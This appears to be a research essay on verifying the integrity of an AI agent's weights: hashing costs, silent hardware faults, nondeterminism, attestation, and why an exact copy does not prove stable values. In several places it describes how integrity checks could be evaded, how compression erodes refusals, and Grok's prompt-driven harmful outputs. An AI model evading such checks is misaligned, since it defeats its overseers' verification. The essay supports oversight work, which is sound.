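Sigstore has published benchmarks for its signing tool, each from a single run. On a server with 48 virtual processor cores, verifying the 14-gigabyte language model Falcon-7B took 11.8 seconds without splitting the files, or about 1.2 gigabytes per second. Splitting the files into one-gigabyte pieces and spreading them over the cores reduced this to 1.8 seconds, or 7.8 gigabytes per second. Even an 8-kilobyte file took 0.6 seconds, so part of each time was fixed overhead and the hashing itself was faster than these rates.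 On a small machine with two virtual cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, verifying the same model took about two minutes with either method. The model didn't fit in memory, so the machine probably spent much of that time reading from disk.

The disk was also the bottleneck in Schrock's test of the 2.2-terabyte Llama model. Hashing took about 1,940 seconds, a rate of 1.1 gigabytes per second, and the time hardly changed as the piece size varied between 10 megabytes and 2 gigabytes.

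Hashing data as it arrives over a slow channel adds almost no time. Kliukovkin measured this on a cloud server with 8 virtual cores. Downloading 140 gigabytes took 2,220 seconds, and hashing the data during the download changed this by less than 0.1%. Hashing it in a separate pass afterward added 53%, because the server had to read everything from its disk again. With 14 gigabytes, which fit in memory, the separate pass added only 7%. Hashing during the download added so little time because the download was slow, averaging 63 megabytes per second. A single core can hash 1.2 gigabytes per second, which is nearly twenty times that rate but too slow for a network link that delivers 12.5 gigabytes per second. On such a link, the operators would need about a dozen cores, or they could run the hashing on the accelerators.

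Gan and Ghodsi built a system that hashes a model in the memory of a GPU, the most common type of accelerator, without first sending it back to the main processor. They report that it was up to 269 times as fast as a processor with 64 cores. They measured that speedup on an RTX A6000 graphics card, using the hash function SHA-3 on GPT2-XL, a model that takes up 8.6 gigabytes. The processor hashed the model in one sequence, which left most of its cores idle, and it has special instructions for SHA-256 but not for SHA-3. With SHA-256, the system was at most 30 times as fast as the processor on the same card and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

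Absolute speeds are more useful than ratios for budgeting. Gan and Ghodsi mention that the processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL. If this was the SHA-3 run, the graphics card took about 0.1 seconds, or 89 gigabytes per second. That is about 11 times the speed Sigstore reached by spreading SHA-256 over 48 virtual cores, so much of the 269-fold speedup comes from comparing a parallel method with a sequential one. Hashing in place needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory, and signing the digest took 9 milliseconds.

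The fastest measurements come from NVIDIA's benchmark of its cuPQC software library, which hashed between 388 and 891 gigabytes per second on one of the company's own RTX PRO 6000 cards, depending on the hash function. The benchmark hashed many separate 8-kilobyte messages, which is the same work as hashing the bottom level of a Merkle tree with 8-kilobyte blocks. The rest of the tree adds less than 2% to the work. A maker's own benchmark probably shows the hardware at its best, so the lower figure is safer to use.

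Spoczynski and Melara (2025), two researchers at Intel Labs, give more optimistic figures in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, but none is a measured throughput. They put the delay at less than a millisecond per gigabyte and state that the time to hash a 100-gigabyte model falls from minutes to seconds, but they give no timings to support either claim. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since at under a millisecond per gigabyte such a model would take less than a tenth of a second. They present a third figure, a terabyte in seconds, as theoretical and derive it from the speed at which the best GPUs can read their own memory, about 3 terabytes per second.

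| Test | Hardware | Data | Time | Speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, files unsplit | server, 48 virtual cores | 14 GB | 11.8 s | 1.2 |
| Sigstore, 1 GB pieces | same server | 14 GB | 1.8 s | 7.8 |
| Schrock, 1 GB pieces | disk-limited machine | 2.2 TB | 1,940 s | 1.1 |
| Gan and Ghodsi, processor | 64-core Threadripper PRO | 8.6 GB | up to 26 s | 0.33 or more |
| Gan and Ghodsi, GPU | RTX A6000 | 8.6 GB | about 0.1 s (derived) | about 89 |
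| NVIDIA | RTX PRO 6000 | 8 KB messages | not given | 388 to 891 |

### The budget for the example agent

Each of the example agent's 16 accelerators holds 62.5 gigabytes of weights, and all 16 can hash their weights at the same time. At a cautious 50 gigabytes per second each, a full check takes 1.25 seconds. If the agent runs a check every hour and stops working during it, it loses 0.035% of its time. At the lower of NVIDIA's measured speeds, the check takes 0.16 seconds and the agent loses 0.0045% of its time. Combining the 16 partial digests and verifying a signature adds some milliseconds.

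A single processor core at 1.2 gigabytes per second would need 14 minutes for the same job, so hourly checks would occupy 23% of that core, though the accelerators could keep working. One core is a tiny part of a system with 16 accelerators, so checking the file on disk this way also takes little of the system's computing power. This method isn't much use for checking the weights in the accelerators' memory, which would first have to be copied to the core.

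A check can also be compared with a language model's ordinary work, which is writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, each accelerator has to read its full 62.5 gigabytes from memory to produce the next token. At 3 terabytes per second, this takes 21 milliseconds. A check also reads every weight once, so it causes about as much memory traffic as a single token, but it takes longer because hashing needs more calculation per byte than the accelerator can do at the speed of its memory. At 0.16 seconds, a check takes as long as about eight tokens, and at 1.25 seconds, as long as 60. These figures are rough because the hashing speed and the memory speed come from different chips.

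The comparison is less favourable for models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many large models do. If the example agent used 5% of its weights at a time, it could produce a token in about one millisecond, and a check would take as long as producing 150 tokens. The check would still take up 0.0045% of each hour, because its duration doesn't depend on how fast the agent produces tokens.

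### How often is too often

Gan and Ghodsi argue that operators should check a model regularly, ideally before every use, because insiders can tamper with it too. They mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. The time this adds depends on what counts as a use. If the check takes h seconds and the agent works for T seconds between checks, the extra time is h/T of its working time.

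| When the agent checks | Working time between checks | Extra time at 0.16 s per check | Extra time at 1.25 s per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 3,600 s | 0.0045% | 0.035% |
| Every minute | 60 s | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| Before each action of 500 tokens | 10.4 s | 1.5% | 12% |
| Before each action of 20 tokens | 0.42 s | 39% | 300% |
| Before every token | 0.021 s | 770% | 6,000% |

Checking the weights when they load adds less time than any of these. Reading a terabyte from disk at 1.1 gigabytes per second takes 15 minutes, and the computer can hash the data as it arrives. If it hashes the weights after they reach the accelerators, that adds between 0.16 and 1.25 seconds. An agent that makes thousands of copies of itself hashes each copy once, but it signs the digest only once for all of them.

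If overhead of up to 0.1% counts as negligible, the agent can run a full check about every three minutes at NVIDIA's lower speed, or every 21 minutes at 50 gigabytes per second. Checking before every action exceeds that limit at either speed. The slowdown is noticeable but bearable when actions are long, but an agent that takes short actions, such as single computer commands, would lose much of its speed.

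An agent could check its weights more often with less overhead by running the check alongside its normal work, when the accelerator is already reading the weights. *SILK* (2026) describes a design of this type, which places small checks among the weights and verifies them as the weights stream in to produce each token.

The agent could also use the Merkle tree to check a random sample of blocks before each action. If an intruder has altered 1% of the blocks, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time, and hashing 300 blocks takes almost no time. Liu and Tsai note that the necessary sample grows in inverse proportion to the number of altered blocks. If the intruder has altered only one of the 122 million blocks, the agent has to check 95% of them for the same chance of finding it. Alternatively, the agent can check the blocks in order, a thousandth of them before each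 action. Each check then takes 0.16 milliseconds at NVIDIA's lower speed, and the agent will find any lasting change within a thousand actions, though it may have acted on that change many times by then.

The chess program is small enough to check without such compromises. A single core can hash its tiny scoring file in less than a microsecond before every move. The language model's operators have no such short file to check first. If the whole chess program takes up 10 megabytes, hashing all of it takes about 8 milliseconds.

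## Checking that the verified copy is what runs

A digest check confirms that a file was correct when a computer read it, but what the agent does also depends on how the hardware then uses that file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore separates the integrity of stored data from the correctness of the computation. Hashing establishes integrity, but somebody has to repeat part of the calculation to test whether it was correct. The reply's second premise, that the bits that pass the check are the bits that run, requires both integrity and correctness. It can fail if the weights change in memory after the check, a chip calculates wrongly, the same weights give different outputs on different occasions, or somebody has altered the check.

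### Weights that change after the check

Many systems hash the weights on the main processor and then copy them to the accelerators. Spoczynski and Melara warn that someone can alter the weights between the check and their use. They propose hashing on the accelerators instead. That prevents this problem at loading time, but an agent may keep the same weights in memory for weeks, so its operators have to repeat the check while it runs.

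The dense version of the example agent can write about 170,000 tokens in an hour. If an hourly check fails, any of those tokens may have come from altered weights. The operators can reload the weights and review everything since the last successful check, but they may not be able to reverse a payment the agent has made. An hourly check would miss an intruder who restored the original weights just before it ran, so checks at unpredictable times work better.

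Most altered bits have little effect, but a few in sensitive places can change how a model behaves. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) added noise to different layers of language models and found that only some layers had a large effect on the output. Meta (2025) describes running the vulnerable layers on better-protected hardware. This is cheaper than protecting the whole model, but engineers have to identify the vulnerable layers again whenever the architecture changes.

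Accidental changes in memory are the smaller worry, since error-correcting codes repair most of them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) therefore ruled out memory as the source of the silent errors they investigated at ByteDance.

The accelerators also hold a cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed, which servers reuse when another request begins with the same text. A digest of the weights doesn't cover this cache. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) mention an attack that uses cached results to carry an attacker's text into somebody else's request. Their system, Vosti, uses hashes to find results it might reuse, but then compares the text itself, so two texts with the same hash can't make it reuse the wrong results.

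### Chips that calculate wrongly

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error message. Error-correcting codes protect numbers in memory, but some of the circuits that process those numbers lack this protection. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) traces silent errors to these unprotected circuits, based on three million simulator-hours of injecting artificial faults into a model of a data-centre GPU.

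*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported that some processor cores at Google made errors that manufacturing tests had missed. The newsletter SRE Weekly (*Issue #273*) quotes their estimate of "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". One core made a consistent mistake when it encrypted data. Decrypting the data on the same core cancelled out the mistake, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. A reliable check of a calculation therefore needs a second machine.

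Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a similar fault that showed up as missing rows in a database. By 2025 Meta reported about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the kind of bit flip that cosmic rays cause. It attributed the higher rate to the density of accelerator circuits. At one in a thousand, the example agent has a 1.6% chance that at least one of its 16 accelerators is defective. A thousand copies of the agent on separate hardware would include about 16 defective chips.

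A defective chip may work correctly for long periods, so incidents are rarer than defects. According to *Silent data corruption*, a set of notes on the problem in AI training, Meta counted six incidents in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, the example agent would have one incident in about 25 years, and a thousand copies together would have one every nine days. These figures leave out unnoticed errors. David Bacon of Google writes that the company's Spanner database catches silent corruption several times a week, and that for every error it catches, some others go undetected.

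Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters to find out why such faults are hard to catch. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked normal. Many faults appeared only with particular operations and ranges of numbers. When the team reran the workloads that had revealed the faults, the worst GPUs failed every time and the least faulty failed about once in 100 million attempts.

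Hashing the weights on a defective GPU may not reveal the defect. Four of the 23 GPUs made errors in matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, but only in some number formats. All four were correct in two common 16-bit formats, while two failed with 8-bit integers, which the example agent's one-byte weights might use. Hashing uses different operations from matrix multiplication, so a GPU could compute the digest correctly and still get the agent's arithmetic wrong. A fault that affects only hashing does less damage, because it just causes a false alarm.

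Errors during training can do lasting damage because they end up in the weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, stayed similar on faulty machines while the weights drifted away from the correct ones. If the operators then hash and sign those weights, every later check will accept the damaged weights. The drift may not affect the model's values, since different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, but if it does, the loss won't show it. Some faults are more obvious. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware faults in 7,664 training runs and found that models tolerated rare faults, but faults in certain circuits and number formats could derail training even at moderate rates.

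Protecting a training run against these errors costs much more than hashing its result:

- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, kept the training of two small language models close to normal despite artificial faults. They repeated the most sensitive calculations and monitored others, which added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.
- Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looked for suspicious updates to the weights and repeated the latest training step when they found one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.
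- Zheng and colleagues measured the cost of computing checksums of intermediate results so that engineers could compare machines. Checksums at the points where machines exchange data added 4.3% to the running time, and checksums after every operation added 684%. Heavy monitoring also changed the timing of the calculations, and two of the defective GPUs then made fewer errors.

Companies pay for such measures because faulty chips waste computing time, whatever the model's goals are. Competition should therefore favour keeping them, unlike checks that protect only the goal.

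### Identical weights, different outputs

Computers store most of a neural network's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

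A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums. One user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large language model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next token. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

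Rounding can only change a choice between tokens that were almost equally probable, so these differences don't mean that the model's values have changed. But they make real faults harder to detect, because two correct runs can give different answers and a mismatch therefore doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The operators can either accept small differences, in which case small faults and careful tampering also pass, or make the calculation deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result.

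How much determinism slows a model down varies widely. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one, still 62% longer than usual. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown for servers with mixed traffic. When one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%.

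Later designs lose less speed. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that pads batches to fixed sizes so that the chip always adds in the same order. The system produced between 15% and 324% more output than the approach that makes every routine independent of batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that response time rose by about 1.8% on one generation of GPUs with a fixed set of software. In training, Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01%, probably because training batches stay the same size, while a server's traffic varies.

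Software may not be fully deterministic even in its deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, in four deterministic configurations. They varied the batch size, how the program divided the prompt, and the use of cached results. Three of the four configurations gave bit-identical results in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every type of test with Gemma 3 4B.

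Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Qin and colleagues also proved that its scheduling and caching don't affect its results, provided that the compiler, the GPU and some of the verification software work correctly. The proof doesn't show that the results are right, because, as they point out, a program that always returned zero would also be deterministic. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but slower than its ordinary ones. It runs on only one GPU at a time, so it couldn't run the example agent.

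The chess program can avoid the problem by using whole-number scores, which add up to the same total in any order. If its search runs on a single core and stops at a fixed depth, a second computer can repeat it exactly.

### When the check itself is altered

An intruder who can't produce weights with the right digest might replace the program that compares digests with one that always reports a match. The operators could hash the comparison program before each use, but then they would need to trust whatever does the hashing, and the same would be true of any further checker they added.

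Hardware makers stop this regress with a root of trust, a small piece of code and a secret key built into the chip. The procedure works as follows:

1. When the computer starts, the built-in code hashes the next program and records the digest before letting the program run.
2. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the software that loads and checks the weights.
3. The chip signs the list of digests with its secret key.
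4. Another machine verifies the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the list with the digests it expects.

In remote attestation, another machine checks the digest of the comparison program. If an intruder replaces the program, its digest changes, and the other machine can refuse to send the agent any work or passwords. Many processors can also run programs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's operating system can't alter. This protection is less mature for accelerators. In 2025, Spoczynski and Melara described it as a future capability of their design, which depends on a new Intel standard for connecting protected programs to GPUs.

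*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a way to use the protected areas that ordinary processors already have, although these are too small for a large language model. The provider runs the model on normal accelerators and records hashes of intermediate results at certain points. The client later picks a few sections of the calculation, which the provider can't know in advance, and a program in the protected area repeats them and compares the results.

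The regress ends with something that nobody has verified from within the system. Attestation relies on the chip's design and on how the manufacturer handles the chip's keys. Anyone who extracts a key can sign a false list of digests, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* explicitly excludes attacks on the protected hardware from its analysis. Cryptographic proofs also depend on trust. For example, the system that Baser and colleagues built requires someone to generate secret numbers at the start, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Even an operator who compares the digest with a printed copy relies on the computer that displays the digest.

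With these methods, the operators need to trust only a small part of a chip instead of a terabyte of weights and all the software around them. They can reduce the risk further by having two machines from different manufacturers check each other, since an intruder would then have to compromise both. As with backup copies, this helps only if the machines don't share the same weakness. These checks take little time at startup, and the main cost is owning or renting the second machine.

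### What each remedy costs and guarantees

The most direct way to check a calculation is to do it twice on separate machines. This detects any fault that affects only one of them, but it halves the output of the available hardware and doesn't show which answer is wrong. With three machines, a majority vote can correct the error, as in von Neumann's design, but output falls to a third. Neither method helps if all the machines loaded the same altered weights. Both need deterministic calculations, or a rule for how much the answers may differ.

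A language model can often check a finished text much faster than it wrote it, because it can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. When Baser and colleagues tested TOPLOC, an earlier method that works this way, it took 81 milliseconds to check an answer that had taken about 10 seconds to write. But the checker needed 71 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the method caught only 83% of the attacks in their tests, partly because it checks only the model's last layer. An exact comparison would require software that gives identical results whether it reads a text or writes it. One of SGLang's deterministic configurations gave identical results in only 3 of 384 comparisons on each of the two models Qin and colleagues tested.

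Operators can save more by repeating only a random sample of the agent's actions on another machine. If they repeat 1%, each corrupted action has a 1% chance of detection, so the first one they catch will, on average, be the hundredth, however rarely the fault occurs. That may be acceptable for an agent that answers routine questions, but not for one that could do irreparable harm in a single action. Operators of such an agent could repeat every high-stakes action and only a sample of the rest. Google already repeats and cross-checks some of the computations in its own software.

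If the agent runs on rented hardware, the provider might cheat, for example by substituting a cheaper model. *TensorCommitments* describes a way for the agent's owner to check for this without running the whole model again. The provider runs the model and computes a commitment, a short tag that fixes all the intermediate results so that the provider can't change them later. The owner then chooses some of those results to inspect. The provider reveals them, with a proof that they match the commitment, and the owner's computer recalculates them from the model's weights. Some of the choices are random, because a provider who could predict them all could cheat on the other results.

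On a model with 13 billion parameters, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the owner's part took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. On three newer models, the provider's overhead was between 0.39% and 0.93%. The system detected 96% of the attacks in the main test. It can miss an error that affects only a few intermediate results, or one small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

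A zero-knowledge proof covers the whole calculation and keeps the weights secret. In the comparison by Baser and colleagues, zkLLM detected every attack, but took 803 seconds to prove an answer that had taken about 10 seconds to produce. The true overhead may be much greater than 80-fold. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that proving a single token from a model of the same size takes up to 15 minutes, and that proofs generally require thousands of times as much work as running the model. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the example agent would need about 17 hours to prove one token.

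| Remedy | Added cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly digest of the weights in memory | 0.0045% to 0.035% of running time | The weights are correct at the moment of the check |
| Repeating 1% of actions on another machine | about 1%, plus the cost of determinism | On average, detection by the hundredth corrupted action |
| *TensorCommitments* | under 1% for the provider | Detection of most tampering (96% of attacks in the main test) |
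| Running everything twice | 100% | Detection of any fault that affects only one machine |
| Running everything three times | 200% | Correction of any fault that affects only one machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | thousands of times the cost of running the model | The output follows from the committed weights and the input |

The lightest checks of the calculation add about 1% overhead, roughly 30 to 200 times as much as an hourly digest. Determinism can add more overhead than the checks, but many operators want it anyway because it makes software faults easier to find. At ByteDance, it cut engineers' debugging time by 70%. An agent that already runs deterministically for that reason would save only the 1% by dropping the sampled checks.

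## What an exact copy shows about an agent's goals

Suppose none of the faults described so far occurs. The operators start a new copy of the example agent, its digest matches the trusted one, the chips calculate correctly, and the same input always produces the same output. The operators then know that the copy will do whatever the original would have done in the same circumstances, but they may still have little idea what that would be.

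CoSAI divides the claims that people can sign about a model into three categories. An integrity claim is that the model has a certain digest. A provenance claim is that somebody made the model by a certain process from certain inputs, such as a particular training set. A generic property claim is that the model has some property, such as a certain test score. "This agent values honesty" is a property claim, and a matching digest supports only the integrity claim. CoSAI warns that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which producers have to establish by testing. If a signed property claim turns out to be false, people can at least use the signature to identify who made the claim and stop trusting them.

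A digest does let the operators reuse a test, whereas an employer who has interviewed one accountant still has to interview the next. Suppose the operators test the agent's conduct in 10,000 conversations and it writes 2,000 tokens in each. At 170,000 tokens an hour, one copy would take nearly five days to work through them in turn. If the operators then make a thousand exact copies, they can check each copy's digest in a second or so instead of repeating the test. Averaged over the thousand copies, the original test takes about seven minutes per copy.

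But the result applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. If the agent passes all 10,000, the operators can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such conversations. A thousand copies that each hold a hundred such conversations a day could still fail up to 30 times a day.

### A goal in its own file

Guarding a goal would be easiest if the agent kept it in a separate file, as the chess program does, because learning new facts wouldn't change the file. When a reader raised this possibility, Finnveden agreed that it would give a straightforward argument for stable goals, since the agent could store the file with enough redundancy and error correction. He added that most of his paper's discussion of preventing drift would then be irrelevant.

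Hashing and error correction do let an agent check, with little computation, that the bits of its goal file haven't changed. But the file refers to concepts that the agent stores elsewhere. This hardly matters for the chess program, because the rules of chess don't change. An agent that acts in the physical world, however, has to revise its concepts as it learns, so the same file may come to describe a different goal.

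An agent's utility function may refer to things in its ontology, which is its model of what exists. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function is still bit-identical, but the new model may contain nothing for the function to refer to. The agent can't make plans until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new model.

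De Blanc worked through a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's method looks for the probabilities with which each new location corresponds to each old one. It chooses them so that each model can predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best solution he found was roughly this:

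| Location in the new model | Corresponding location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's goal translates cleanly because only the new right end corresponds to the old one. If the agent had instead wanted to stand at the third of the four locations, the same table would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five locations and about 0.5 to the third, although the original goal gave no location an intermediate value.

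The search for a translation also started from random values and ended at several different solutions. De Blanc ran it ten times and reported the best result. Two agents with identical goal files could therefore translate them differently. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this option because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal, which is only a proxy for it. Designers could also build an agent that keeps its original ontology and describes every discovery in the old terms. Its utility function would always apply, but the agent would become more and more confused if the old terms were too limited for what it observed.

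Some concepts should survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, considered two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them using different internal concepts. They proved that one agent's concept can always be worked out from the other's if it meets two conditions:

- Each part of the observations is enough on its own to determine the concept.
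- Once the concept is known, one part of the observations gives no further information about another.

One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every sizeable portion of the gas has the same temperature, and once that is known, the detailed state of one portion reveals nothing more about the others. De Blanc's temperature goal should therefore survive the switch to quantum physics, at least where the two theories make the same predictions about the gas.

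Wentworth and Lorell also proved that, without further assumptions, this guarantee holds only for concepts that meet both conditions. It is much less clear whether "harm" or "consent" would meet them. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree about the observations, whereas agents often adopt a new model because it makes different predictions. And it shows that a translation exists, but not which part of the new model contains the concept.

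A similar problem already affects the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the same full text of OpenAI's document and asked whether particular responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three together scored 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles. The researchers had designed the scenarios to bring values into conflict, so agreement about ordinary requests is probably higher. If an agent takes its values from a document, its operators have to verify both the document and the model that interprets it.

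### Values with no file of their own

The learned values of a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change, are as easy to copy exactly as a program, even though they are spread across the weights. A hash function treats the weights as a string of bits, so no one has to identify which ones matter. An exact copy contains whatever combination of weights makes the example agent honest, and the digest covers that combination. The copy also includes the concepts those values depend on, which a separate goal file leaves out.

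Spreading a value through a system may even protect it. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel says that a system "possesses" a goal if its memory and reasoning would rebuild the goal after somebody deleted the sentence expressing it, much as a person's honesty depends on habits and memories as well as on a stated principle. A goal that was only stored would be lost. He proposes to measure this by damaging a copy of the agent in a controlled environment and timing its recovery, but he had not yet run the experiments when he wrote. A value that many parts of the system could rebuild would be harder to delete than a stored sentence, but also harder to find and read.

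If the operators improve the chess program's search code, they can still check its scoring file against the original. But nobody knows of a set of weights in a language model that they could check this way.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closest, for the habit of refusing harmful requests. The researchers took pairs of models, one with safety training and one without, and transplanted blocks of weights from the first into the second to find which ones produced refusals. MLP layers, which process each token separately, mattered more than attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and blocks near the middle of the network mattered most. But the blocks interacted, and transplanting more of them sometimes made the second model refuse fewer malicious requests. The operators therefore couldn't hash only the blocks that seem to produce refusals, since a block's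 effect can depend on the rest of the network. Refusal is also only one of the dispositions that make up an agent's values.

So the operators can only check whether the whole network is an exact copy. The result can mislead them, because the digest may differ even when the values are the same, and it may match even when the agent behaves differently.

### Different digests, same values

Rearranging a network's parts can change the digest without changing what the network does. Suppose one unit in a layer multiplies its input x by 3 and another multiplies it by 1, and the next layer multiplies the two results by 2 and 5 and adds them. The output is 2 × 3x + 5 × 1x = 11x. Swapping the two units along with their weights changes the order of the numbers in the file from 3, 1, 2, 5 to 1, 3, 5, 2, but the output is still 11x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys this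 and other changes that preserve a network's function. The number of ways to order a layer of 10,000 units has more than 35,000 digits. Nearly all of these orderings would give the file a different digest, while the outputs would differ at most by rounding.

Other false alarms are more common in practice. CoSAI mentions that websites may offer the same model in several file formats. These files have different digests even when all their weights are identical. The operators can deal with this by converting a trusted copy themselves and recording a digest for each format. Training also changes the digest, just as completely when the agent learns a supplier's new address as when it learns to cheat the supplier.

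Compression is a harder case because it may or may not change the agent's values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. In one test, Kaya forced each reply to a harmful request to begin with a few compliant words and then checked whether the model continued. At 8 bits per weight, only 7% to 35% of the copies' replies matched the original's token for token. Between 3% and 10% of replies switched between harmful and harmless, but the switches nearly cancelled out. No model's overall rate of harmful replies moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. For the 8-bit copies, a digest mismatch would have been a false alarm about the model's general tendencies, although some individual answers did change.

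With 4 bits per weight, two of the three models changed in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue a harmful reply it had been forced to begin.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger changes in an audit of 51 combinations of model and compression method. In nine of them, text quality improved, or fell by no more than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Anyone who tested only quality would probably have approved these copies.

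| Source | Model and compression | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | compliance with jailbreaks | 45.0% before, 34.8% after |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | harmful continuation of a forced start | 18.0% before, 24.2% after |
| Kaya | Qwen3-4B, default 4-bit | both of the above | no significant change |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B, 4-bit (GPTQ method) | refusal of harmful requests | down 68 points |
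| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit (AWQ method) | refusal of harmful requests | down 23 points |
| Kadadekar | four models, 8-bit | refusal of harmful requests | changed by at most 2.6 points |

The same Llama model became more cautious in Kaya's test and less cautious in Kadadekar's, but the tests used different compression methods and prompts. In both, 8-bit copies changed little, and one popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, hardly affected refusals. Both tests covered only small models, with at most about seven billion weights, and relied mainly on other language models to judge the replies. A model with a trillion weights might respond differently to compression.

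Kaya's main experiment suggests that operators can't rely on the size of a change to the weights to decide whether to investigate it, because the effect depends on exactly which weights change and in which direction. Kaya shuffled the rounding errors that 4-bit compression introduces and added them back to the original weights. The total error was as large as before, but the average effect on refusals across several shuffles was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the effect. With only half of the real error, the Llama model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

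Measurements inside the network didn't help much either. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal. Kadadekar found that this direction was almost the same in every compressed copy tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

The operators should therefore treat a compressed copy as a new agent until they have tested it. For the example agent, this means testing the one-byte version that will run. Tests of the original alone would not cover that version, and no digest can replace the missing tests.

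### Same digest, different conduct

A language model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives. This includes the system prompt, standing instructions that the operators put before every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

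Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company again blamed the prompt, which contained an outdated instruction, rather than the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the problem began with an update to other code in the system. If xAI's explanations are right, a digest of the weights would have matched throughout both incidents.

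This kind of miss is easy to prevent. A system prompt is short and supposed to stay the same, so the operators can hash it along with the weights and the surrounding code, which adds well under a second. The rest of the input, such as conversations, search results and the agent's notes to itself, is supposed to change. The operators can hash a record of it to prove that nobody has altered the record afterwards, but that doesn't show how the text will affect the agent.

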